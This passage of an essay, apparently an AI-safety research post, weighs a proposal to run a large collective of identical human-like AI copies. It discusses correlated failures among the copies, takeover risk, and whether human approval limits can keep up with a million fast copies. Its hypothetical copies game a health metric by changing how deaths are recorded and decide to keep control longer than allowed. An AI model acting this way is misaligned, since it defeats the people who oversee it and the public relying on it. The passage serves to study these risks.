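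In the comments, Ngo argued that anyone who predicts a danger greater than all earlier ones needs a correspondingly thorough argument. Wei Dai replied that the prediction is not so bold, because a civilization's risk of damaging itself seems to grow with its power, and cited the two world wars, nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. This trend rests on a few cases, all of which humanity has survived. But it is a trend among humans, so there is no obvious reason it wouldn't apply to a collective of human-like copies.

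### What identical copies change

Human societies survive many bad decisions because people disagree, and some officials refuse an order or some employees report a crime. In a collective of identical copies, either nearly all would object or nearly none would.

Suppose some strange situation has a 1 percent chance of making a copy behave dangerously, and 1,000 copies encounter it. If they fail independently, about ten go wrong and the rest can stop them. If they fail together, there is a 99 percent chance that none go wrong and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do, with no copies left to stop them. The average number of failures is ten in both cases, but only the second could end in a takeover. Real copies would fall between the two cases, because each has read different text while working.

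Matolcsi's sixth step depends heavily on this. The hope is that more copies will notice bad behavior than will join in, which is reasonable if their failures are independent. But same-model groups have a low effective number of members, which suggests that adding observers of the same kind would give much less protection than adding as many independent ones. One commenter thought that even copies of a perfectly well-intentioned person could cause a catastrophe, because they would all share that person's blind spots. Another doubted that good intentions would survive great power, since it is hard to think clearly about choices that trade some people's lives for others'.

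Shared aims also have advantages. Copies with the same aims don't have to bargain, hide information or guard against betrayal, and they have less reason to fight one another. If their aims are good, this makes the group more useful and more stable.

It would also make bad aims more effective. When Shen and colleagues told some agents to ignore ethics, the teams with the best combinations of business and ethics scores were often those whose members had all received the same kind of instructions, good or bad. A lab could mix several models to reduce shared failures, but it would then have to handle more disagreement.

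### A bad search and a powerful group

The danger that a strong search exploits a proxy is easy to confuse with the danger that a group with ordinary human faults gains great power. As an example of the first, suppose a lab asks its collective to reduce deaths from heart disease. If it has a million copies propose plans and keeps the one with the best predicted statistics, it may get a plan that changes how doctors record causes of death. Both a better measure of health and weaker selection would help.

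Suppose the copies find a real cure through years of ordinary research. Hospitals come to depend on them, then governments do, and the copies begin to make decisions that nobody outside the group can follow. They may think they know best, ignore a side effect that each assumed another copy was checking, or decide to keep control for a little longer. These failures don't come from exploiting a score, so a better score would not prevent them.

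The proposal addresses the danger of a bad search if the lab avoids strong selection. But it increases the danger of a powerful group by adding speed and numbers. Copying decent people helps, because few people would want everyone dead, but decent people have started wars and neglected dangers they knew about. A powerful group could also bring back the danger of a bad search if it decided that strong selection, or a stronger AI, would get results sooner.

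Protection against a powerful group has to come from limits on what it can do, such as outside approval for major actions, and these limits slow it down. If each of a million copies at 100 times human speed needed a person's approval once per subjective month, people would face 1.2 billion requests a year. If the group instead submitted one overall plan per subjective month, people would face 1,200 a year, or a little over three a day. A team could read that many, but it would have only a few hours to judge each plan for a month of work by a million researchers.
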